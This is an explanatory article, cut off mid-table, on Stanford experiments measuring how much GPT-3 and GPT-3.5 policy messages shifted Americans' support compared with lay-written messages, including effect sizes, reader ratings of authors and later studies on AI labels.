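# The Stanford experiments on GPT-3 and policy persuasion: design, effect sizes and reader ratings

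## What did the researchers test, and how were the messages made?

In November and December 2022, Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel, Johannes Eichstaedt and Robb Willer at Stanford University ran three survey experiments to test whether political messages written by a large language model (LLM) could change Americans' opinions about public policy. An LLM is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to an instruction. The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, to argue for policies such as a smoking ban and a carbon tax. People who read these messages ended up about 2 to 4 points more supportive, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read something unrelated. Messages written by ordinary people worked about as well.

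### The question in 2022

Much of the earlier research on AI-written text asked readers what they thought of it, such as whether it seemed credible or whether a message about COVID vaccines gave them a reason that mattered to them. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure readers' attitudes directly. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, they point out that messages people like are often also persuasive, but making a message more likable does not necessarily change anyone's attitude.

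They also write that nobody had yet tested whether LLM-written messages shift views on policy issues, which is a little too strong. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, had found that news text from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, did little to change readers' views on foreign policy. But in May 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University reported in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* that the share of survey respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. And in December 2021, a year before the Stanford studies, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, had 8,221 Americans read either real foreign propaganda or GPT-3's versions of it. They published later, and they measured agreement with claims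 about the world (for example, that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians), not support for a policy.

So the Stanford team was not quite first, but it tested messages on domestic policies, used a publicly available model (CSET had needed special access to GPT-3), and compared the results with messages ordinary people wrote from the same instruction. Willer later told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the question was whether AI messages could be "as persuasive as messages that were generated by humans".

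There were decent reasons to expect that messages written by an LLM would fail to persuade people. Human-written political messages usually have small effects in experiments, and real campaigns often have no detectable effect. Persuasion may also require knowledge of the topic, clear reasoning and a sense of how the other person sees things, and many Americans hold firm views on polarized issues. But LLMs already wrote more fluently than the average person, and a model trained on a vast amount of text might select strong evidence and arguments more systematically than a person would. Bai and colleagues thought the reasons on each side were balanced enough that they did not predict whether the model or humans would be more persuasive.

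### From preprint to journal

The four researchers released the work as a preprint, before journal publication, in February 2023. Stanford announced it on February 27 in *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), published by its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The first abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted under the same title, mentioned only GPT-3 and gave a total of 4,836 participants. A reworded abstract of the same preprint, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues* (2023), named both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and gave the same total.

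*Nature Communications* published the final version on July 1, 2025. It added Shane Muldowney as an author and replaced "artificial intelligence" in the title with "LLM-generated messages". The published total is 4,829, seven fewer than in the preprint. All design and sample figures below come from the published version.

### Three studies, six policies

The researchers sorted participants into groups, or conditions, according to what they read:

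- In the LLM condition, a participant read a message drawn at random from those the model wrote.
- In the Human condition, the message came at random from those written by lay people, meaning ordinary survey participants and not professional campaigners.
- In the Human-in-the-Loop condition, the participant read a model-written message that another person had picked as the most persuasive of five.
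- In the Control condition, the text was neutral and had nothing to do with the policy.

Studies 1 and 2 used all four conditions. Study 3 dropped the two that involved human writers or selectors and divided its participants among four policies instead.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration |
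| Model | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
| Date of model messages | October 26, 2022 | December 3, 2022 | December 8, 2022 |
| Date of registered plan | November 14, 2022 | December 5, 2022 | December 24, 2022 |
| Source of participants | Prolific | Prolific and CloudResearch | Prolific |
| Answered the recruitment notice | 2,096 | 3,541 | 1,795 |
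| Analyzed | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Conditions | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Control |

Prolific and CloudResearch are online services that researchers use to pay people to take part in studies. The registered plan, or preregistration, is a public, dated document in which researchers commit to their questions, sample size and analysis. Bai and colleagues set targets of 1,200, 2,000 and 1,600 participants in theirs, and they report no departure from the planned analysis in any of the studies. Keeping to the plan matters a good deal when effects are small, because a researcher who can choose among many analyses afterwards will often find one that gives a positive result.

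Study 3 had no Human condition, so the published design compares AI messages with human ones for only two of the six policies, the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban. For the other four, it compares people who read AI messages only with people who read a neutral text. Stanford HAI nevertheless wrote in 2023 that the AI messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics".

### How the messages were made

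For Study 1, the researchers gave the model a short instruction that began, "Please try your best to write a message of about 200 words". They asked for a message that could persuade a reader to agree with this idea: "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." They collected 50 messages from this one prompt. For Study 2, they asked for about 250 words in favor of an assault weapon ban and again collected 50 messages. For Study 3, they kept the 250-word request and collected 15 messages for each of the four policies, with ideas such as "The US should have a federal carbon tax." The model wrote 160 messages in total.

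The prompt included no facts, description of the reader or suggested tone, so I expect the LLM condition shows roughly what the models produced with minimal effort, not the best a skilled operator could have got from them. CSET had already concluded that GPT-3 became considerably more capable when paired with a good operator and editor, and Goldstein and colleagues also got more persuasive text by improving their prompts.

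A single message might contain an unusually good or silly argument, which would skew the results. Drawing at random from 50 messages makes the average effect a better indication of how persuasive the model's messages tend to be.

The human messages came from Prolific participants, 50 for each of the two policies. These writers got the same prompt as the model. The researchers also told them that a future participant would read the message and report any change in support, and offered a $100 bonus to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. Messages had to be at least 125 words long in Study 1 and at least 200 in Study 2. Writers also had to favor the policy themselves, with a score of 60 or more out of 100 on the support questions.

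The human and model messages differed in length as well as authorship. The model's messages were nearly a fifth longer on average than the lay writers' in both studies, at 189 words compared with 158 in Study 1 and 285 compared with 242 in Study 2.

The people who wrote the human messages were amateurs, though the prize gave them a reason to try. In later work on persuasion by language models, Hackenburg and Ibrahim object that messages written by non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms can be of poor quality. The objection is fair if one wants to know how GPT-3 compared with a campaign's copywriter, but it has less force against the comparison the researchers claim to have made, which is with a citizen arguing for a view they hold.

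For the Human-in-the-Loop condition, the researchers recruited another 300 people as curators in each of Studies 1 and 2. Each curator read five messages, drawn at random from the model's 50, and chose the one most likely to persuade a future participant. Curators, like writers, had to score at least 60 in support of the policy. This condition therefore used the same texts as the LLM condition but in different proportions, since messages reached more readers if more curators chose them and were dropped if none did. If the 50 messages were all about equally persuasive, even perfect curators could not have improved the result much.

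The three neutral texts were also human-written, and covered residential mobility, the history of skiing, and the licensing of events in a midsize town. Study 3 reused these and added a fourth. The neutral texts gave the Control group something to read between the first and last sets of questions, so any drift merely from answering the questions twice should appear in every group and cancel out.

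### One participant, from first answer to last

Participants in Study 2 consented to take part for a small fee, read a brief explanation of an assault weapons ban and answered five questions about it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave details such as their age, gender and party, and passed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who click without reading.

Her policy support score is the average of her five answers. When a question is reversed, so that a high number means opposition, the researchers first subtract the answer from 100. If she answers 40, 55, 50 and 45 on four questions and 40 on a reversed one, the last becomes 60 and her score is 50. Averaging makes sense only if the questions measure roughly the same thing, and they did. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was between 0.95 and 0.98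 throughout.

The survey then randomly assigns her to one of the four conditions and shows her one message, without telling her whether a person or a program wrote it. She reads it once and cannot reply, a format later researchers would call a static message, as opposed to a conversation. She then answers the five support questions again, followed by questions about how smart or ethical the policy is, what the author seemed like, and who or what probably wrote the text.

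Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the message, including things nobody measured. If their final support differs by more than chance would produce, the message most likely caused the difference.

### Why the researchers asked twice

People's starting opinions on gun control can lie anywhere on the scale, while one message might shift them by 2 or 3 points. If the researchers had asked only at the end, that shift would have been hard to see against the much larger differences between one person and the next. Asking at the start as well lets them compare people who began in the same place. For Studies 1 and 2 they registered this regression:

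final support = a + b₁ × LLM + b₂ × Human + b₃ × Human-in-the-Loop + c × starting support + error

Each condition's variable equals 1 for people in that condition and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b₁ is the difference in final support, in points, between people in the LLM and Control conditions who started with equal support. The Control condition has no term because it is the baseline. To compare the model with human writers, the researchers dropped the Control group and made the Human condition the baseline. To compare curated messages with uncurated ones, they used the LLM condition as the baseline instead. The Study 3 equation has one condition variable and also adjusts for the policy.

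The gain depends on the correlation, r, between the first score and the last. Adjusting for the first score leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variation in the last. At r = 0.9 that is 19%, so a study needs about a fifth as many people for the same precision. According to Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a survey that asks only afterwards needs around 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, while one that asks before and after needs about 200 to 600.

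Bai and colleagues calculate that their actual samples gave them a 95% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.85 points in Study 1, 1.87 in Study 2 and 1.23 in Study 3. Study 3 could detect the smallest effect despite having fewer people than Study 2, mainly because it divided them between two conditions instead of four.

Asking people the same questions twice may distort their second answers, because they may stick to their first answers to look consistent or say what they think the researchers want to hear. The Stanford paper relies on Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021). Their paper, *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs across six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking twice made the measured effects slightly but fairly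 consistently smaller. In the three experiments that used separate groups, as the Stanford ones did, the effect was smaller under the before-and-after design in all nine tests, by 10% to 56%, although only three of those differences were statistically significant. Jordan and colleagues still recommend the design for most purposes. If the same thing happened in the Stanford studies, the reported effects are somewhat too small, which is less worrying for a claim that the messages worked than if they were too large.

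### Who was in the samples, and who was not

The analysis included 57% of the people who answered the recruitment notice in Studies 1 and 2, compared with 90% in Study 3. In all three studies, the researchers excluded people who skipped any of the initial support questions, failed the attention check, quit before being assigned to a condition or were under 18. They also removed repeat entries from the same participant and anyone who left a support question blank at the end, which nobody did in Study 3.

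Studies 1 and 2 also excluded people whose starting support was above 95. These people had almost no room to move up, so including them would have pulled the average effect toward zero. This rule probably explains much of the gap in retention between the studies, though the paper does not break the exclusions down by reason. Because the researchers applied the rule before assigning conditions, it does not bias the comparison between groups. However, the results for the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban describe only people who were not already fully convinced, whereas Study 3 included strong supporters.

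The samples also differ in how well they represent the US population. Study 1 used a convenience sample of whoever signed up. For Study 2, the researchers balanced the parties, with 780 Democrats, 760 Republicans and 476 independents. Only Study 3 matched the population on gender, race and age, but it did not match on politics. In that study, 809 participants called themselves Democrats and 333 called themselves Republicans, about the same ratio as in Study 1.

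Every persuasive message in the three studies argued for its policy, so no participant read a case against a smoking ban or a carbon tax. The studies included no policy that Republicans typically champion, such as looser gun laws. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to test whether the models could persuade people with false information.

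## How far did the messages move people's views?

In all three studies, people who read a message from GPT-3 finished more supportive of the policy than people who read a neutral text. The gap was 3.62 points for the smoking ban, 1.81 for the assault weapons ban and 3.15 for the four Study 3 policies combined. Each gap is the regression coefficient b, which compares people who started with equal support. For example, if two people began at 50 on the smoking ban and the one who read a neutral text about the history of skiing finished at 51, the regression would predict about 54.6 for the one who read GPT-3's message.

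| Difference from Control, in points (95% confidence interval) | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Study 3, four policies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
| Human | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | no such condition |
| Human-in-the-Loop | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | no such condition |

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and none of these seven intervals includes zero. The weakest of the LLM results, on assault weapons, has a p-value of 0.002. If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about two experiments out of a thousand. Bai and colleagues also analyzed each person's change in support, without adjusting for their initial level of support, and got very similar results.

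The smoking effect is twice the size of the gun effect, but this is weak evidence that views on the less polarized topic were easier to move. Based on the two published intervals, the difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 4 points. The studies also used different models, message lengths and participants. Study 3 included two polarized topics, a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and its effect was still above 3 points.

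### Points on a scale, not shares of people

These figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of people who changed their minds. The two are easy to confuse. Walsh, for example, writes that LLMs may shift opinions only "by a small percentage".

An average gain of 3.6 points could come from every reader moving 3.6 points, or from one reader in ten moving 36 points and the rest not moving. Either way, we can't tell from the average how many people crossed from opposing a smoking ban to supporting it, because that depends on how many started just below the middle of the scale. CSET's earlier finding on sanctions against China was about the share of respondents who held a view, so its size can't be compared with the Stanford figures.

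According to the 2023 article from Stanford HAI, shifts of a few points could be significant across a whole voting population. That is possible, but converting points into votes would require knowing how many voters are close to undecided and whether their survey answers predict what they do at the polls.

### The missing sixth policy

For Study 3, Bai and colleagues report one combined effect in the article and put the results for each policy in the supplement. Stanford HAI listed five of the six policies as ones on which readers became "significantly more supportive": the smoking ban, gun control, the carbon tax, the child tax credit and parental leave. The list omits the sixth, automatic voter registration, and neither the article nor Stanford's announcements of it give a separate figure for that policy.

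The effect on voter registration was presumably not statistically significant by itself. With about 400 people per policy, the interval around each estimate would be roughly 1.7 points either way, so a smaller estimate would not have been significant. But if the true effect had been 3.15 points for every policy, the voter registration result would have had only about a 1 in 25 chance of not being significant. So if it wasn't significant, the messages probably moved people less on that policy than on the others. The combined figure is solid evidence that GPT-3.5 could persuade people across these policies on average, but weaker evidence that it could do so on each one.

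### Were the messages as persuasive as human ones?

In the 2023 preprint, Bai and colleagues wrote that the model's messages were "as persuasive as messages crafted by lay humans". In the journal version, "as persuasive as" became "similarly effective", which is the better wording.

The model's messages did slightly better than the human ones on the smoking ban, by 0.26 points (interval −1.60 to 2.12), and slightly worse on the assault weapons ban, by 0.52 points (interval −1.74 to 0.70). Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is statistically significant. The comparisons involve 600 and 1,008 people respectively, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025).

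But failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none. A more useful question is how large a difference could still be there. Bai and colleagues do not combine the two comparisons in the article, but it takes only a few lines to do so from their published figures. The usual method gives more weight to the more precise study:

combined difference = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1 / (standard error)²

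The standard error is half the width of the interval divided by 1.96, which gives 0.95 for the smoking ban and 0.62 for assault weapons. The weights are therefore about 1.1 and 2.6, and

combined difference = (1.1 × 0.26 − 2.6 × 0.52) / (1.1 + 2.6) ≈ −0.3

with an interval from about −1.3 to 0.7. For comparison, the same method puts the average effect against Control at about 2.4 points for the model's messages and 2.7 for the human ones.

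The best estimate is that the model was slightly less persuasive than the lay writers, by an amount too small to matter. At the ends of the interval, its messages could have been about half as effective as theirs or about a quarter more effective. A 2-point gap in either direction looks very unlikely, but a 1-point gap in the humans' favor is quite possible. An equivalence test, which checks whether the difference falls within a margin considered too small to matter, would show equivalence with a margin of 1.5 points but not with a margin of 1.

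Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors of 24.57 for the smoking ban and 22.74 for the weapons ban. This kind of Bayes factor (BF01) is how many times more likely the data are if there is no difference than if there is some difference. A factor of 23 sounds much more decisive than an interval that allows a difference of a point or more.

The Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis assumes is possible. If it treats very large gaps as likely, a small observed gap counts heavily in favor of zero. Suppose the possible differences follow a bell curve centered on zero. By a rough calculation, getting a Bayes factor of about 23 from the assault weapons result requires a standard deviation of around 20 points, roughly ten times the effect of the messages. With a standard deviation of 1 point, which seems a more sensible guess about how far two sets of short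 essays might differ, the factor falls to about 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. I would therefore put little weight on the Bayes factors and rely on the intervals.

The intervals also cover only the two policies with human-written messages, so Stanford HAI's "across all topics" is too broad. Even on assault weapons, the estimate slightly favored the human-written messages.

### Did it help to have a person choose the message?

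The largest effect in the project, 5.04 points, came from smoking-ban messages that a person had picked from five. Messages used without this selection had an effect of 3.62 points. In the direct comparison, choosing added 1.45 points for the smoking ban (interval −0.43 to 3.34) and 0.52 points for the assault weapons ban (−0.70 to 1.74). Both intervals include zero, so the benefit of choosing is uncertain.

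When Bai and colleagues analyzed the two studies together, the gain from selection was 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88 and a p-value of 0.052, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Weighting the studies by precision instead, as in the calculation above, gives a gain of about 0.8 points and an interval from −0.2 to 1.8. The data are compatible with no benefit from selection and with a fairly large one, since a gain of 0.94 points would make the average message about 40% more effective.

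The selected messages did not clearly beat the human-written ones either. They led by 1.68 points on smoking and 0.01 on assault weapons. The combined lead was 0.56 points, with an interval from −0.94 to 2.06.

Curators could be expected to add a modest gain at most, because they had to guess which message would work, and Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople are not very good at this. The curators also couldn't edit a message or ask the model for another, so the experiment did not test the kind of skilled operator and editor CSET had in mind.

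### Who moved most

The averages conceal some variation between readers. Bai and colleagues looked for it by pooling Studies 1 and 2 and letting the effect of a message depend on the reader's party:

effect of message = b + d × party

Here party runs from 0 for a strong Democrat to 1 for a strong Republican, in seven steps. For the model's messages, d was −5.16, with an interval from −8.16 to −2.16. In other words, the estimated effect on a strong Republican was about 5 points lower than on a strong Democrat. If the average participant was near the middle of the party scale, an average effect of 2.4 points would split into about 5 points for strong Democrats and roughly nothing for strong Republicans. (The formula assumes a straight line between the two ends, so these are not averages that anyone measured in each group.)

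Human-written messages showed much the same pattern, with d at −3.93 and an interval from −6.95 to −0.90. This suggests that the party difference comes more from the policies or the readers than from anything peculiar to AI text. For the messages that curators selected, the estimate was −2.42, which was not statistically significant.

The model's messages also had a larger effect on people who already favored the policy. Each additional point of starting support increased the effect by 0.05 points, so someone who started at 80 would gain about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. This is a little surprising, because people near the top of the scale have less room to move. Walsh reports that the AI messages strengthened supporters' convictions, and that Willer sees a risk that this will increase polarization.

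I am less sure about this finding than about the party one. The corresponding figure was 0.00 for human-written messages and 0.01 for the selected ones, neither significant. The model also wrote the selected messages, so if its writing were especially likely to harden existing opinions, I would expect to see some of that effect there too. The analyses were also exploratory. The researchers had not committed to them in advance, and they tested several possible differences between readers.

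Even the party result fits at least two explanations. Democrats might be easier to persuade with short essays in general. Or people of any party might be more receptive to arguments for policies their side tends to support, and support for gun control comes mostly from Democrats.

The data cannot distinguish between these two explanations without a message in favor of looser gun laws. Democrats should move more on that message too if they are simply more persuadable, but Republicans should move more if agreement with the message is what matters.

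### Did participants just give the answers the researchers wanted?

Most people who answered the same questions before and after reading an essay in favor of a ban could work out what the researchers hoped to see. If some of them raised their answers to be helpful, part of the measured effect would be what researchers call a demand effect rather than persuasion.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that demand effects could have contributed to their results. They consider these effects unlikely to explain the results alone, because they do not usually occur in online survey experiments, but they call for more research. They cite *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, in which Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average, this information made no detectable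 difference to the results. Offering people money to respond as the researchers hoped sometimes did, but not on average.

A more recent test is closer to the Stanford design. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, asked 749 people on Prolific how warmly they felt toward the average person on their own political side, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then flashed images too briefly to have much real influence, and asked again. They told one group that the images were designed to increase warmth, which raised the share who thought this was the hypothesis to 60%, compared with 31% in the control group. Yet warmth in the group that was told rose by 0.11 points less than in the control group, with an interval from −1.02 to 0.80.

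Woodley and colleagues pooled this experiment with two others and concluded that demand effects in such studies are unlikely to exceed 0.2 standard deviations. The Stanford effects on smoking and on the Study 3 policies were about 0.35 standard deviations of the change in people's views, judging from the published intervals. The effect on assault weapons was only about 0.2, so this evidence gives less reason to rule out demand effects as the explanation.

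Asking the same questions twice makes a study's purpose more obvious, but the before-and-after design seems to shrink effects slightly rather than inflate them. Jordan and colleagues also point to an experiment by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which many students whose answers had changed said their opinions had not. If they had been adjusting their answers deliberately, they would presumably have noticed. Economists reviewing the wider evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with participants changing their answers to suit the researchers.

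I think readers' desire to please the researchers is unlikely to explain away the main result, but it is a bigger problem for the comparison with human writers. Any such desire would probably raise the measured effects of GPT-3's essays and people's essays by about the same amount, making the two look closer in relative terms than they really were.

### How long did the change last?

Participants answered the second set of questions straight after reading, and the researchers did not contact them again. The researchers therefore measured the shift of 2 to 4 points while the arguments were still fresh and participants had not heard the other side.

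The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the safety testing of a newer model, describes a different kind of experiment that did include a later follow-up. It tested whether spoken messages and conversations could change party preferences among more than 3,800 people. Immediately afterwards, the AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, almost no effect remained, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the clips. A written argument about a carbon tax might have a more lasting effect than a voice clip about a political party, especially if the reader had no firm opinion before, but the Stanford surveys ended too soon to test this.

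## How did readers rate the policies and the authors?

After answering the final support questions, participants in Studies 1 and 2 rated the policy and the message's author from 0 to 100. They rated how far they agreed that the policy was, for example, a smart, compassionate or ethical idea, and how well words such as "angry" or "logical" described the author. The evaluation questions that Bai and colleagues list are about the policy, although they refer at one point to evaluations of "the messages". Their main results don't include a score for how persuasive the text itself seemed.

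### Why a persuasiveness rating would not have been enough

A persuasiveness score can be misleading. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), including Voelkel and Willer, had 1,596 people rate the persuasiveness of 56 short messages about staying home early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The four messages they chose for further testing had scored about 0.3 to 0.5 points above a standard public health message, on a scale from 1 to 9. But in experiments with another 3,719 people, none of the four consistently increased intentions to follow guidelines such as wearing a mask more than the standard message did.

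Readers who find a message convincing often move further toward its conclusion than readers who don't. But this pattern is among readers of the same message, so it doesn't show whether messages with higher average ratings change more minds. Researchers still disagree about how much this distinction matters in practice. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a long-running study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive also did more to reduce their later interest in vaping. Ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide in some settings.

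### The policies looked better, whoever wrote the message

Readers of the model's messages rated the two policies more favorably than the Control group did. Across Studies 1 and 2 combined, they rated the policies 2.91 points smarter (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 4.36), 4.70 points more compassionate (2.55 to 6.84) and 3.11 points more ethical (1.14 to 5.08). The human-written messages produced almost identical gains of 2.80, 4.59 and 3.15 points. Model-written messages selected by curators produced gains of 3.89, 3.49 and 2.87 points, with no clear advantage over unselected ones.

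In direct comparisons, the LLM and Human conditions differed by 0.12 points or less. As with policy support, the intervals are wide enough to include a real difference of a point or two in either direction. Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors in favor of no difference of 48 for "smart" and far above 10,000 for "compassionate" and "ethical". The last two are hard to believe. All three differences are close to zero, and the estimates for "compassionate" and "ethical" are less precise than the one for "smart", so they can't provide hundreds of times more evidence. A calculation error seems the most likely explanation.

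These ratings are consistent with the main result but add little independent evidence for it. Agreeing that a smoking ban is "a smart idea" is close to expressing support for it, and participants who raised their support scores to please the researchers would probably have raised these ratings too.

### The authors seemed different

The author ratings are more informative than the policy ratings. Readers rated GPT-3 and the lay writers differently as authors, even though they didn't know who had written their message.

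| How the author seemed | LLM minus Human, in points (95% confidence interval) | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | +3.62 (1.34 to 5.90) | Yes |
| Logical | +3.47 (1.33 to 5.61) | Yes |
| Angry | −7.25 (−9.95 to −4.55) | Yes |
| Given to story-telling | −9.44 (−12.46 to −6.42) | Yes |
| Smart | +2.21 (0.08 to 4.34) | No |
| Unique | −3.91 (−6.75 to −1.07) | No |

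The biggest gaps were in story-telling and anger. Only Study 2 asked about story-telling and uniqueness, so the ratings in those two rows are for essays about assault weapons and may not apply to a less contentious subject.

Bai and colleagues tested twelve traits. If the two kinds of author had been the same on every trait and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 46% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Bai and colleagues therefore corrected the p-values, which rose from 0.042 to 0.504 for "smart" and from 0.007 to 0.084 for "unique". Both corrected values are the original multiplied by twelve, which is stricter than the Bonferroni–Holm method they name. That method would give about 0.056 for "unique", still just short of significance.

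There was no significant difference in how assertive, moral, warm, authentic, creative or interesting the authors seemed to readers. The lack of a significant difference in warmth and creativity is a little surprising, given how much more story-telling readers noticed in the human messages.

### Almost nobody suspected a machine

In Study 2, the researchers asked participants who had most likely written their message. The options were an adult, a group of people, an expert on the topic, an AI program, an intelligent adolescent, an elementary school-age child, or "other". In the LLM condition, 94.4% chose something other than the AI program, as did 94.7% in the Human condition and 92.3% in the Human-in-the-Loop condition.

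Of the people who read an AI message, 5.6% suspected that AI had written it, compared with 5.3% of those who read a human message. The few who suspected AI were apparently guessing.

The list of answers may have contributed, since it offered several kinds of human author but only one AI option. Timing probably mattered too, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week before the researchers registered Study 2, and many participants would never have knowingly read an essay by a language model.

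### Would it have mattered if readers had known?

The Stanford experiments can't answer this. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, again including Willer, studied the question in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), using a July 2024 survey of 1,601 Americans. They first released the results in 2025.

The researchers had GPT-4o write one message of about 100 words on each of four subjects: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, and social media companies' liability for harmful posts. They corrected the factual errors by hand. Each participant read one of the four messages. One group was told it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another was told it came from a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. To make the labels more believable, the survey had participants choose from ten supposed AI models,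 experts or messages.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same experiment, reports that average agreement with the message's position rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjusting for starting views and subject, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96), and the difference between the AI label and the human label was −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80).

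So the AI label might have reduced the messages' effect by up to about a fifth relative to no label, but probably not more. The reduction may have been larger relative to the human expert label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, and when Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who doubted theirs, the gap between the AI and human expert labels widened to −1.82 points (interval −3.74 to 0.10). Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label is the relevant one for a law requiring labels on AI text, because human-written text would normally carry no label.

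The shifts of 9 to 11 points are before-and-after changes, with no comparison group that read a neutral text, so they do not show that GPT-4o was several times more persuasive than GPT-3. The researchers also chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and they reminded participants of their first answer when asking the question again. The "expert" label may also have made the model look more persuasive, and a plain "AI-generated" notice could have a different effect.

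Readers suspected AI authorship more often in this later experiment than in Study 2, although the comparison is rough because the question and the texts were different. In the group with no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have had unusually little effect on their messages because the messages relied on facts and expert sources, which can persuade people whoever presents them. This would plausibly also apply to GPT-3's essays, since readers rated their author as informed and logical. A label could even help in some cases. Walsh describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to arguments against their own views if they thought the arguments came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent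 on persuading them. But these experiments measured openness and willingness to share the arguments, not support for a policy.

Other information about the source can matter much more than the fact that it is AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. In the United States, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT's persuasive effect fell by 28% when people first read a warning that it leaned toward the other party.

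A warning about persuasive intent would probably have made less difference with the Stanford messages than with a chatbot, because an essay calling for an assault weapons ban is obviously meant to persuade, while a chatbot can seem like a neutral source of information. But readers might still have reacted badly if they had learned that a campaign had a machine write thousands of such essays.

### What was different about the texts

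Readers' impressions match some measurable differences in the writing. Bai and colleagues compared the model's 100 messages from Studies 1 and 2 with the 100 by lay writers, mostly using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and negations.

The model's messages averaged 237 words, compared with 200 for the lay writers' messages. Words of more than seven letters made up 25.6% of the model's text and 21.5% of the human text. The model wrote at about a twelfth-grade reading level, and the lay writers at about an eleventh-grade level. The program also scored analytic thinking from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more formal, logical language. The model scored 83 and the lay writers 59.

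The lay writers used "I" and related words about 1.3 times per message. In all 100 of the model's messages together, there were probably only two or three. The model preferred "we", with about six uses of it and its relatives per message compared with three in the human texts. Lay writers used "they" and negations such as "not" about twice as often. This gives some idea of why they came across as angrier and more personal: a smoker's daughter can write about her father, while GPT-3 tended to write about what we owe our communities. (The example is invented, but the difference in pronouns is real.)

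The program's scores, which are based on word counts, did not always match readers' impressions. The scores showed no clear difference in emotional tone between the human and model messages, yet readers thought the human authors were angrier. The model's messages also scored far lower on authenticity, at 7 compared with 30 for the human messages, but readers did not see their authors as significantly less authentic.

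The data don't show whether GPT-3's essays worked because they were analytical, since the essays were also longer, more formal and less personal, and the researchers did not vary length and style separately. The extra 37 words might have helped by making room for another argument while the impersonal style reduced support, or the reverse.

### Did the impressions cause the persuasion?

Bai and colleagues tried to find out with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable. Take the impression that the author was logical. The standard method fits two equations to the people in the LLM and Human conditions:

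perceived logic = i + a × LLM + error

final support = j + c × LLM + b × perceived logic + d × starting support + error

The indirect effect through perceived logic is a × b. The first term, a, is how much more logical the model's messages made their author seem. The second, b, is how much higher final support was for each extra point of perceived logic, among people who read the same kind of message and started with the same support. The indirect effect was 0.38 points and a was about 3.5, so b must have been roughly 0.11.

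| Impression of the author | Indirect effect, LLM compared with Human, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
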